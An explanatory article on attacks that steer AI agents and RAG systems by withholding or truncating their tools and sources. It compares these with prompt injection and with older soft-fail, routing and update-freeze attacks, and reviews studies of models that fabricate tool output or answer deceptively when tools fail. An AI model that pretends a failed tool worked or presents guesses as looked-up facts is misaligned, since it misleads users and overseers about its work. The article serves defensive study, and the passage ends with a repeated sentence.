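# Attacks that manipulate AI outputs by selectively degrading context and tools

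## What does it mean to manipulate an AI system by taking information away?

In a selective degradation attack, the attacker changes an AI system's answer by blocking, slowing or cutting short some of the sources and services the system consults. The attacker does not need to insert any false text. This kind of attack falls between two older concerns of computer security, outages and tampering, and has become more important because many AI products now look things up before they answer.

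On its own, a language model answers from parametric memory, the information it learned in training. That memory stops at a cut-off date and includes nothing about this morning's news or a company's private files. Developers fill this gap with two designs, which often overlap.

### How information reaches the model

The simpler design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model then answers from them. Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits a collection of documents into passages and stores them in a searchable index. The system cannot retrieve a document that never entered the index or has dropped out of it. When a question arrives, a search program compares it with the index, ranks the passages by how well they match, and passes on only the top few. If the limit is ten, the model does not see the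 eleventh passage, even if it is useful. The system then joins the question, some standing instructions and the chosen passages into one text, cutting or shortening whatever does not fit in the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The model then writes an answer from the resulting text.

The second design is the agent, a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, calling tools and reading their results. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, describes how software prompts a model, processes its output, for instance by picking out a function to call and its inputs, and includes the result in the next prompt. Each such request to outside software is a tool call. The harness is the ordinary program code that runs the calls and returns the results,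 and it is the model's only contact with the outside world. If a database returns five hundred rows and the harness keeps the first hundred, the model works from only those hundred.

Agents add places where information can go missing. A tool may return an error, an empty result or only part of a result. The harness that runs the agent also cancels a slow call after a set period and usually caps the number of steps. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave their test agents twenty steps per task and cut off shell commands after thirty seconds. Under limits like these, a source that is slow enough is effectively unavailable, and repeated attempts to reach it use up steps that the agent needed for something else.

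Many systems also have a fallback for when their first choice fails, such as a cached copy, another tool, a weaker model, or the model's own memory. Fallbacks keep a service running, but they can also replace better information with older or poorer information, and the answer may read exactly the same.

### One supplier, three reports

In a hypothetical example, a furniture maker buys hinges at €2.10 each and is considering changing supplier. One of its buyers asks an agent to report on a candidate firm and gives it three tools: a news search, the official company register, and a database of recorded prices.

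When all three tools work, the register shows that the company is active and files its accounts on time. The news search finds a strike that was settled in the spring. The price database returns forty sales from the past year at an average of €2.20. The agent reports that the company looks sound and charges about 5% more than the current supplier.

Now suppose the price database is down and the tool call returns an error message. This is a loud failure, meaning the agent has a clear sign that something went wrong. It can try again, stop, or report what the other two sources gave and say that it could not compare prices. But it can also mislead the user by taking a figure from an old cached list or from its training and presenting it as current.

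In the third case, the database responds promptly, in the right format and without an error, but returns only the twenty older sales, which average €2.00. The twenty newer sales it leaves out average €2.40. This is a quiet failure, one that looks like success. The agent reports that the firm looks sound and charges about 5% less than the present supplier. The omission reverses the agent's recommendation, even though every record it used is genuine and a buyer who looked up any one of them would find it correct.

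Kaynar and colleagues recorded a real case of the same kind. A file read returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. The researchers, not an attacker, caused the fault, using a method called fault injection to study how agents cope with ordinary breakdowns.

The buyer can end up with one of three results. The first is a refusal, or abstention, in which the agent says it cannot determine the answer. The buyer loses time but isn't misled. The second is an honest partial answer, which gives the findings on solvency and labour relations and says that the price is missing. Its value depends on the buyer reading the caveat and on no later program removing it. The third is a fabrication, a wrong or unsupported claim stated as fact. Kaynar and colleagues similarly grade their runs as correct, fabricated or honest failure, though they have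 no separate grade for honest partial answers. They argue that how an agent fails matters as much as whether it fails, since people can recover from an admitted gap but will probably act on a fabricated figure. Later experiments show that how often agents fabricate depends heavily on the kind of fault.

### From lost availability to lost integrity

In security, availability means that people can reach a service or a piece of information when they need it. Integrity means that information and outputs are correct and that no attacker has altered them. Vassilev and colleagues apply both ideas to generative AI. In what they call an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's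 objectives instead.

The third supplier report does not fit the first of these definitions well, because the buyer received a complete-looking report on time. Twenty price records that the system relied on became unavailable, and the report was wrong as a result. This happens only when the answer depends on the missing records and the system answers without them. The buyer would have had an ordinary outage if the agent had stopped, and a report that was correct by luck if the newer prices had matched the older ones.

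The effect of such an attack therefore depends largely on what the system does when a source or a check is unavailable. A system fails open if it carries on without the source or check, and fails closed if it stops. If a system always fails closed, an attacker who can cause only loud failures can cause only an outage. Failing closed does not protect against quiet failures, because the system has no sign that it should stop. Stopping is also not always the right choice. A buyer of hinges, for example, may well prefer two thirds of a report to none, provided it is labelled as two-thirds complete. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), which deals with agents whose protective services fail, holds that an agent should be able to finish the task if a legitimate equivalent route exists, and that stopping is correct if no safe route remains.

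Causing a fault is also not enough for manipulation, because a random outage may mislead the agent in a direction that nobody wants. In the example, the surviving half of the records happened to be the cheap half. With the other half, the agent would have reported an average of €2.40 and put the buyer off the supplier by exaggerating a small difference. To steer the answer, an attacker needs some influence over which information disappears, or at least some idea of how its absence will change the result. This is harder than causing a fault, so an experiment in which agents go wrong after accidental faults does not by itself show that an attacker could choose which wrong answer they give.

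### Taking text away and adding it

The better-known attacks on language models work by adding text. In prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions that the model follows instead of its proper ones. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides these instructions in a web page or document that the system will later read. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false or specially crafted material in the training data. In a related attack on RAG systems, the attacker plants it in the documents that the system searches.

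Some defences against these attacks try to detect what the attacker added. For example, Vassilev and colleagues list filtering instructions out of third-party data before the model reads it. Such a filter would find nothing in the supplier case, because the twenty remaining records contain no instructions or falsehoods.

*The Detour Is the Danger* describes unusually clearly an attacker who adds nothing. The attacker can cause limited failures in services such as file backup, content scanning or access checks, but cannot modify prompts or tool descriptions, or call the later operations directly. The agent alone decides whether to retry, stop or make a new plan. The paper notes that a tool's error report can thus influence the agent "without malicious instructions". These services protect the user rather than supply facts, so the harm is more an unsafe action than a skewed report, but the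 same kind of attacker power matters for both.

In practice, some attacks belong to both families because they add text in order to take something away. An attacker can add a "blocker document", whose only effect is to stop a RAG system from answering, or inject an instruction telling a chatbot that it is not allowed to use its search function. It makes sense to class these as mixed cases, since a defence that catches the added text will stop them but will do nothing against a service that fails to respond.

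### Where the public taxonomies put it

Catalogues of threats to AI systems tend to list outages and wrong answers under separate headings. None of the most relevant entries mentions that an outage can lead to a wrong answer.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues comes close to describing this kind of manipulation in two places. Its main text on indirect prompt injection classes an injected prompt that bars a model from using certain tools, such as a search service, as an availability attack, and one that makes a system suppress or hide certain sources as an integrity attack, though the user loses a source in both cases. For generative AI, the taxonomy's index lists data poisoning, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection as the routes to an availability violation, and all three involve adding something. (Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy has carried a notice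 of an unspecified error on the page where this list begins, but the main text on indirect injection agrees with the list.) The taxonomy also sets out four powers an attacker may have: control of training data, the ability to send queries, control of resources that the system will read, and control of the model. Control of resources, which the taxonomy links to indirect prompt injection, means the power to modify documents or web pages. The four powers do not include merely being able to make a resource unreachable.

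MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, defines "Impact" to include both disrupting availability and compromising integrity, but it lists attacks on each as separate techniques. "Denial of AI Service" means flooding a system with requests or sending it inputs that waste computing power. "Cost Harvesting" means driving up the victim's bill. "Erode AI Model Integrity" means degrading performance with adversarial inputs until people lose confidence in the system. In all three, the attacker sends something to the AI system and leaves the sources it draws on intact.

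OWASP, a community organisation for software security, keeps a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers excessive use of a model, which can lead to denial of service, runaway costs and theft of the model. Misinformation, meaning false output, has a separate entry. The 2026 edition also keeps the two apart, in sixth and seventh place according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The 2025 entry on consumption recommends "graceful degradation", which means designing a system to keep some of its functions under heavy load instead of failing completely. This is sound advice for keeping a service running, but the entry includes no warning that a partly functioning service can produce a misleading answer, such as a supplier report written from two and a half sources.

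OWASP's separate list for agents, introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), has a closer match in "Cascading Failures". Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) explains this as a single error or false signal in one agent spreading through others linked to it. A half-empty price table could be the first error in such a chain, but the category describes how the error spreads and doesn't address what caused it.

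Researchers have been more willing to treat removal as a form of corruption. *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious tools installed in agents, classifies the deletion of files and database records under integrity because it corrupts the stored state that the agent's later tasks depend on. Wei, Hu and colleagues go further in their survey, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), which groups the suppression of good evidence with the planting of bad evidence. It covers attacks on fact-checking systems at any point where someone creates, stores, retrieves or ranks evidence. They conclude that the integrity of evidence depends partly on whether reliable material "remains retrievable, salient, and properly ranked". Of these classifications, theirs is the closest to the supplier case, but a database that returns half its rows does not fit neatly into any of their categories,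 which are altered evidence, poisoned collections and manipulated retrieval.

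## How have attackers used outages to push older systems onto weaker or staler information?

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Web browsers, internet routers and software updaters rely on small pieces of outside information to decide what to trust, and each has at some point kept running when that information was missing. Most public knowledge of these weaknesses comes from researchers who tested attacks so that developers could fix the flaws, rather than from records of real crimes.

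In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block access, which someone soon notices, whereas a mistake in one that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let people in, "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use". They were writing about design mistakes, but an outage can have the same effect, because a check that looks for bad entries on a list finds none if it cannot reach the list. They also advised scepticism towards systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the right answer may have changed.

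### Browsers that carried on without an answer

When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Revocation does not change the file, so the browser needs current information from the authority to detect it. For years, browsers got this information by contacting the authority's server while opening the site.

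A browser that gets no reply to a revocation check can reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail). Browsers generally chose soft-fail. Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, explained why in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. Some requests fail by chance. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often show a secure login page while blocking the certificate authority's server. And if every browser required a reply, anyone who knocked out one authority's server could take down many websites.

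Three years earlier, Langley had tested the consequences for ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) by placing a small program between the browser and the internet that let secure connections through but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 on Windows removed a badge that marks specially vetted sites, a change Langley missed at first because it was so slight. Chrome 12 showed the same warning it used for pages that mix secure and insecure content, and Langley suspected that many people would ignore it.

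The value of a soft-fail check, which passes when it gets no answer, depends on whether the attacker it is meant to stop can also block it. To use a stolen key, an attacker must first intercept the victim's traffic, and someone who can do that from a fake Wi-Fi hotspot can usually block the revocation check too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Langley's 2014 post describes an exception, in which an attacker emails someone a malicious program. The attacker may not control the recipient's network, so even a soft-fail check on the program's signature makes the attack harder.

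One fix was to deliver revocation information before the browser needed it. In 2012, Chrome's developers planned to drop most live checks and send browsers a list of important revocations through the normal update channel. An attacker would then have to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of blocking one check during the attack. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, recent versions of the list held only about 1% of roughly four million revocations. In 2025, Mozilla gave desktop Firefox users a compressed list of all revocations recorded in public certificate logs. Firefox updates this list every twelve hours, downloading about 300 kilobytes a day.

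Langley instead preferred certificates that last only a few days. An authority could then "revoke" a certificate by not renewing it, and an outage of a few hours at the authority would not matter. An attacker who blocked the renewal would gain nothing, because the browser would reject the expired certificate.

### Internet routes that lose their check

The internet consists of separate networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. The protocol for these announcements, BGP, does not by itself check them, so one network can announce another's addresses and draw in traffic meant for them. This is called a hijack, and configuration errors cause more hijacks than attackers do.

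A system called RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks run a program, the validator, that fetches these records from public repositories and passes the results to their routers. An announcement that contradicts a record is invalid, and the router can reject it. If there is no record, the status is "unknown" and the router lets the announcement through, since many address holders have never published one. A false announcement can therefore change from invalid to unknown if the record it contradicts goes missing.

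*Stalloris* (Hlavacek, Jeitner and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker could cause this by preventing validators from fetching records. At least 47% of the public repositories were vulnerable to one version of the attack, and every validator program then in use was vulnerable to a malicious repository. The researchers estimated that 20.4% of the older, still widely used IPv4 address space was affected.

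An attacker who stalled a validator had to keep the outage going long enough for the validator's stored records to expire. *Stalloris* (2022), the researchers' account for the Asia-Pacific internet registry, APNIC, explains that validators kept their last good copy of the records and went on using it to expose false announcements until it expired.

Developers have since fixed the specific problems, but networks must still choose whether to accept routes they cannot validate. Hlavacek and colleagues warn that if networks refused all such routes, a victim might lose contact with many more networks than the one the attacker wanted to hijack. They therefore mainly recommend hosting the repositories on robust platforms to make an outage less likely.

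Developers also limit how long validators spend downloading. In a follow-up study, Hlavacek, Jeitner and colleagues (2023) found these limits too loose to stop attacks, yet strict enough to cause a failure rate of 11.78%. Stricter limits would make attacks harder but cause many more failures. They concluded that no setting would solve both problems, and proposed a new algorithm for sorting and limiting the work, which prevented both attacks and failures in simulations. Time limits are generally imprecise, because a legitimate source with technical problems can be as slow as a hostile one.

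The *Stalloris* paper suggested that removing manifests, the signed lists of what an RPKI repository should contain, could make the attack harder because the attacker would have to wait longer for records to expire. Job Snijders, a network engineer, called this bad advice in a comment on the APNIC post, arguing that without manifests, validators would lose a way to detect that someone had deleted records or replayed old ones. Both points have merit, because short-lived data exposes withholding sooner but also shortens the attacker's wait.

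### Software updates that stop arriving

A program that updates software needs to know which version is newest. On Linux, a package manager handles updates, downloading software from a central repository or from a mirror, which is a copy of the repository, often hosted by an outside organisation. Digital signatures prevent a mirror from forging a new package, but it can still serve an old one with a known security hole, because the old package's signature is still genuine.

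Cappos, Samuel and colleagues found in *A Look In the Mirror* (2008) that all ten package managers they studied were open to this kind of withholding. To see how easily an attacker could start running a mirror, they invented a company with a fictitious administrator, rented a server for $200 a month, and applied to mirror five popular Linux distributions. All five accepted. The researchers served only correct, current files, but the computers that connected to their mirrors included military and government machines.

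The main attacks take their names from The Update Framework, a specification for secure updating that grew out of this work. Its *Security* page describes a rollback attack as one in which the attacker presents files older than those the client has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the files the client already has, so the client never learns of newer ones. An older version of the page also lists slow retrieval, in which the attacker sends data so slowly that the update never proceeds.

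The 2008 study also shows that the effect of an outage depends on what the package manager does next. Debian and Ubuntu served security fixes from a repository separate from their ordinary mirrors. If that repository went down, the package manager skipped it and continued with the mirrors, so a malicious mirror could supply outdated packages. openSUSE sent clients through a central service that itself supplied the list of current packages. If that service went down, clients got no updates, but a mirror could not pass off old packages as current.

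The Update Framework deals with freezing by means of a small signed file called the timestamp. It identifies the current catalogue of the repository and carries a version number and an expiry date. An automated process signs a new one at frequent intervals. When a client checks for updates, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. It downloads the timestamp and checks the signature.
2. If the version number is lower than that of the timestamp it already holds, it rejects the file and reports a possible rollback attack.
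3. If the expiry date has passed, it rejects the file and reports a possible freeze attack.
4. It fetches the catalogue and checks that it matches the timestamp. It also rejects a catalogue from which certain previously listed files have disappeared.

This does not guarantee that updates arrive. Under the specification, an attacker who controls the connection can always block them, and the goal is only to make sure that the client detects it. An attacker can also hide a new release until the current timestamp expires, so the interval between signatures matters. Protection against slow retrieval was weaker. The older security page says that the framework's own reference software offered only limited protection, and the current page no longer lists the attack.

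Regular signing also has a drawback, because an accidental failure in the signing process will stop legitimate updates. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures, or "heartbeats", by far the most controversial part of the framework and says they address a fairly narrow threat.

Expiry dates had opposite effects in routing and in software updates. The *Stalloris* attacker wanted the records to expire because routers then stopped checking, whereas an attacker who freezes updates wants to avoid expiry because the client then raises an alarm. The protection an expiry date gives depends on what the system does after the date passes, and this would also be true of dates attached to the documents that an AI system retrieves.

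### Failures that the monitor misses

A fallback or an alarm works only if some part of the system detects a problem. In 2017, Ryan Huang and co-workers described a common way for detection to fail in large cloud systems, which they called gray failure. In *Gray Failure*, a talk about experience at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, Li and Huang (2024) argue that the key feature of gray failure is "differential observability", meaning that a system's failure detectors may register no problem while the applications that depend on the system are impaired. For example, a database might answer a monitor's tiny test query at once while customers' larger queries time out. The monitor would count the database as healthy, and the system would not switch to a backup.

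Li and Huang argue that subtle faults of this kind tend to cause the major breakdowns in cloud services, because operators have ample resources to repair the failures they can detect. Azure responded by making its components' definitions of failure more consistent.

These are accidents, but an attacker could produce the same disagreement on purpose. Many Linux distributions automatically checked whether their mirrors were up to date. Cappos and colleagues argued, but did not test, that a malicious mirror could serve current files to the checker and different ones to its users. The half-empty price database in the furniture maker's supplier report would also pass a simple health check, because it responded promptly and in the right format.

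### Written rules and improvised ones

In the browser, routing and update cases, the attacker did not need to forge anything. Old certificates and old packages carried genuine signatures, and a missing routing record left nothing to check. The software also fell back according to a rule that somebody had written in advance. Some of these rules were poor, but people could discover them. Langley could learn how a version of a browser behaved by blocking its checks once, and developers could change that behaviour for everyone by releasing a new version. The Update Framework leaves some error handling to the software that uses it, but a programmer still has to write that handling in advance.

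An agent has some written rules, such as the time limits and retries in its harness, but once the harness returns an error, the model chooses what to do next. Nobody has fully specified that choice, and it can vary with the wording of the error or from one run to the next.

This makes an agent harder for an attacker to predict, and the agent can respond better than the browsers did by explaining in plain words what it could not verify. But it also makes the agent harder to test. Testers can no longer learn the rule from one blocked request, so they have to repeat the failure many times and count the outcomes. Developers can instruct the model to stop when a source or check is unavailable, but the model may not comply. To enforce Saltzer and Schroeder's safe default, they have to write it into the harness.

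## What does a model answer when some or all of its sources are missing?

When an agent loses its sources, whether it admits the gap or answers anyway depends largely on what its model learned in training. In the experiments below, which involved no attacker, the testers removed information themselves, simulated ordinary breakdowns or used documents that happened to be incomplete.

### When every source fails

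OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety tests, includes one of the clearest tests of how models answer when they lose all their sources. OpenAI gave its models questions that they needed a tool, such as a web browser, to answer, and then disabled the tool or made it return error codes. The older reasoning model o3 gave deceptive answers in 61% of cases, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Because an error code is a clear sign of failure, o3 often had evidence that its search had failed and still answered as if it had worked.

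OpenAI calls an answer deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that could not browse is deceptive if it gives a correct figure and implies that it has just looked it up. If it says it could not browse and then guesses wrongly from memory, it has been honest. The 11% therefore does not estimate how often gpt-5-thinking gives false information when its browser fails.

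The same card reports that when OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. In coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, such as a missing network connection, the rates were 47% and 17%.

OpenAI traces the problem partly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards the results. A grader can mistakenly accept a confident wrong answer. Suppose it gives one point for any answer it accepts and nothing otherwise. If a model has no working browser and its guess has a one-in-five chance of being accepted, it earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying that it could not look. Over many rounds, this kind of training makes the model more likely to guess.

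To train gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks without the necessary network access or hardware, some had broken tools, and some were requests with an important part removed, such as the image a question was about. OpenAI had created the obstacles, so it knew when an admission was the right answer.

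The tests with broken tools and missing images closely resemble this training, so the large improvements in them may not carry over to every kind of gap. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. On the questions that called for abstention, o3 abstained 44% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 53%. This is some evidence that the training transferred poorly, but not proof, because AbstentionBench differs from the other tests in several ways, including its many kinds of faulty question.

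Models that answer about the same number of questions correctly can differ greatly in how often they guess at the rest. OpenAI also asked its models short factual questions without web access. The small model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and left about half unanswered. A user who had lost web access would have received nearly three times as many false answers from the older model.

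### Missing tools and missing attachments

Anthropic published more recent figures for its Claude models in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes two sets of 500 prompts. The "unavailable tools" prompts ask the model to run code, read a file, run a shell command or query a database, although it has no tools and nobody has told it that it has any. Anthropic counts a response as a hallucination if it leads the user to believe that a tool ran and makes up the output. The "missing references" prompts mention something that is missing, such as an attachment that was never included or an earlier conversation that never took place. The honest response is to ask for what is missing.

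In June 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, and three earlier models. The percentages are the share of responses that contained no such invention.

| Model | Unavailable tools | Missing references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Mythos 5 made something up in 18% of the cases where a reference was missing, about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes this to the model's general tendency to attempt an answer instead of declining. The same tendency helped it answer more knowledge questions correctly than its predecessors did.

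The rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 26% to 95% on the unavailable-tool prompts overstates the progress. Anthropic built the set by selecting prompts on which Opus 4.6 hallucinated, to make a hard test for later models, and a model will do badly on a collection of its own mistakes. The 26% figure comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview. The summary also reports that earlier models often wrote out invented tool calls and results, as if a shell or database had really run.

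Anthropic's test also differs from an attack on a working agent because the tool never existed and the model had only one message to answer. An agent under attack might have used the same tool successfully minutes earlier and already have half of the results. OpenAI's broken browser is closer to that situation.

Anthropic has measured this behaviour in its later models as part of a wider automated audit. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines "input hallucination" as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model did this less than previous ones. But on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Opus 5 had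 changed in a similar way. On one closed-book test, its accuracy was 11% higher than that of Opus 4.8, and its hallucination rate was 6% higher.

An agent whose search tool has failed must not pretend that the search worked, and it must also recognise when its own memory is too weak to replace the search. Recent Claude models seem to have become less likely to pretend that a search worked, but more willing to guess.

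Whether that readiness is a fault depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Anthropic's net score for closed-book tests is the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones, with nothing for an abstention. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess changes the score on average by *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so guessing raises the expected score whenever *p* is above 50%. This is why Opus 5 could get a better net score than Opus 4.8 while giving more wrong answers. A 50% threshold may suit a quiz, but a buyer about to sign a supplier contract would probably prefer a much higher one.

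In some cases, recent models have almost stopped guessing. In another test for the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic asked the model for the exact command to operate a piece of software it had not seen in training, and gave it no way to look the command up. Opus 4.8 nearly always answered that it did not know, a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7.

### When agents fall back on memory

The tests so far mostly count honest and dishonest responses, and do not measure how useful an answer from parametric memory is when a tool fails during a real task. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They placed a program between the agents and their tools that could delay, drop or corrupt a response, or replace it with an error.

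To make the mix of faults realistic, the researchers classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. Most reported failures were permanent and loud, and explicit errors made up 71% of the resulting mix. The researchers ran two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses on 25 tasks, repeating each task three times, for a total of 450 runs with the fault program switched on.

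The average task-completion score, as judged by another language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but about 93% of the runs still finished. The models usually gave much worse replies rather than failing outright. The larger model was no better at maintaining its normal performance, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

The agent tried a different tool after 57% of failed calls and the same tool again after 21%. After the remaining 22%, it made no more calls and finished its reply, which Iannillo and colleagues call "fallback". Fallback includes answers from memory, but also cases where the agent gave up or answered from results it already had. The 22% is therefore not the rate at which agents resort to memory. It also excludes cases where an agent drew on memory after trying another tool, which can happen too.

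The fallback rate was 49% and 44% in two harnesses but 11% in the third. Iannillo and colleagues attribute this to how the harnesses decide when to stop. The number of faults per run may also explain much of the difference, because a run can end only once, however many calls fail first. Runs in the third harness had 8.6 faults on average, and one ending for every 8.6 faults is about 12%, close to the measured rate. Runs in the other two harnesses had only about two faults each.

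A more direct sign of answering from memory is what the researchers call "tool bypass", in which a run produces a plausible answer without evidence from the proper tools. This happened in 27 of the 450 runs with injected faults (6%), and in 21 of 450 runs where the same program was in place but injected nothing. In 17 of the 27 runs, the agent had not called a tool at all, so no fault could have reached it. Bypass increased under faults in only one harness, from three runs to nine, which could still be chance.

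In individual runs, answers from memory scored well on some tasks and poorly on others. One agent converted units of measurement without calling the conversion tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for task completion. Another lost access to a listing of academic conferences, answered from memory, and scored 9.4. That second score may be too high, because the user wanted upcoming conferences and remembered dates may be out of date. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring rewards some answers that have no support from tools. A comparison of the programming interfaces of GitHub and GitLab, written entirely from memory, scored 4.4. An agent that lost its source of software documentation and answered from general knowledge scored 0.2.

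The same pattern appears when the researchers group the tasks by subject. In pure calculation tasks, the median score under faults was 60% of the score without them. In tasks that needed live data, such as weather or current game statistics, it was 6%, and in two tasks about financial markets it was 4%. Some groups contained only two tasks, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction makes sense because training gives a model facts that many documents repeat and that seldom change.

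Newer models have more recent training data, which helps a little when sources are missing. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, lists a knowledge cut-off of May 2026, so the model may be able to give facts from that spring without a search. The gap between the cut-off and the present grows as long as people use the model, and even a recent cut-off doesn't provide private or live information.

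In the supplier example, a furniture maker asks an agent about the price of hinges. The agent can probably still explain what a hinge is if it loses access to an encyclopedia, but without the price database, any current price it gives is a guess. Removing a source does the most damage when the agent has no other source for the information, so tests that use general-knowledge questions will tend to understate the harm.

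The MCP experiment also shows how scoring can discourage honesty. When a map search failed, one agent told the user that the tool was unavailable and suggested another approach. It scored zero on every measure because it gave no answer based on the tool. Iannillo and colleagues point out that current scoring methods do not distinguish an agent that correctly recognises an outage from one that fails to use its tools. Developers who selected models by such scores would recreate the incentive that OpenAI tried to remove from its training.

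The faults in this study imitate accidents. Iannillo and colleagues expect that an intelligent adversary could cause more harm than their figures suggest. They also left out an important fault, in which a result arrives with part of its content missing.

### When the documents do not settle the question

Partial loss is harder to study than total loss because the model still has some material, and researchers must determine whether it is enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition for RAG systems. A question and its retrieved documents have sufficient context if and only if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in the documents. The context is insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

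One of their examples is the question of which country Ali lives in. A document that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. If the document also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to Marseille.

To apply the definition to large collections, the researchers had a language model label each case. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test examples. The researchers then asked several then-current models to answer questions from three standard collections, with the retrieved documents attached, and marked each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination.

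Adding documents made the models more accurate overall but less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no documents and on only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's fell from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is expected, since a model with good documents has less need to abstain. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any documents may make a model more confident, whether or not they contain the answer.

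If that explanation is right, partial loss could be more misleading than total loss. A model that receives no source text has an obvious reason not to answer, but a few related paragraphs may be enough to make it try. These models are now old, and the size of the effect varied too much between them to assume it holds for current ones.

With insufficient context, the better models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, or the documents supplied part of it and training supplied the rest. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. A system that declined to answer whenever its context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

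Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate, and had the system abstain when the combination predicted a hallucination. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered by 2–10%. They had less success fine-tuning a small open model on examples in which the right response was "I don't know"; it still hallucinated more often than it abstained. OpenAI's later results suggest that training can work better, at least with reinforcement learning and when the gaps are similar to those in training.

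Later tests also suggest that models handle missing information best when there is a sign that it is missing. If a prompt mentions an attachment, for example, the model can infer that one should exist. In another test, Anthropic gave models a small data set with some faulty entries, and code that handled those entries badly, for instance by recording a failed measurement as zero. If one of four sensors fails and the other three read 20 degrees, such code reports an average of 15. Earlier Claude models, especially Opus 4.5, often noticed the problem but reported the number anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first never to report a false number in this test, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed equally well.

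In these cases the question or the data points to what is missing. A search result that omits a document usually doesn't, which limits how much the idea of sufficient context can help. Context counts as sufficient if the documents support a plausible answer, even if that answer is false or other documents exist. Joren and colleagues chose this definition deliberately, since a system in use has no answer key to consult. When the price database returned only its twenty older records, for example, those records supported a plausible average price. A rater that saw only those records would probably call them sufficient, and even a model that is good at abstaining would have no reason to abstain.

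### Why it matters which documents go missing

How misleading an incomplete set of documents is depends more on which documents are missing than on how many. Suppose a hotel has ten reviews, six unfavourable and four favourable, and an agent can retrieve only five of them.

Suppose a hotel has ten reviews, six of them unfavourable, and an agent can read only five. If the other five are missing at random, the expected share of unfavourable reviews among those it reads is still 60%. If the missing five are all unfavourable, the share falls to 20%. The agent reads five genuine reviews in both cases, but in the second it will probably report that guests like the hotel.

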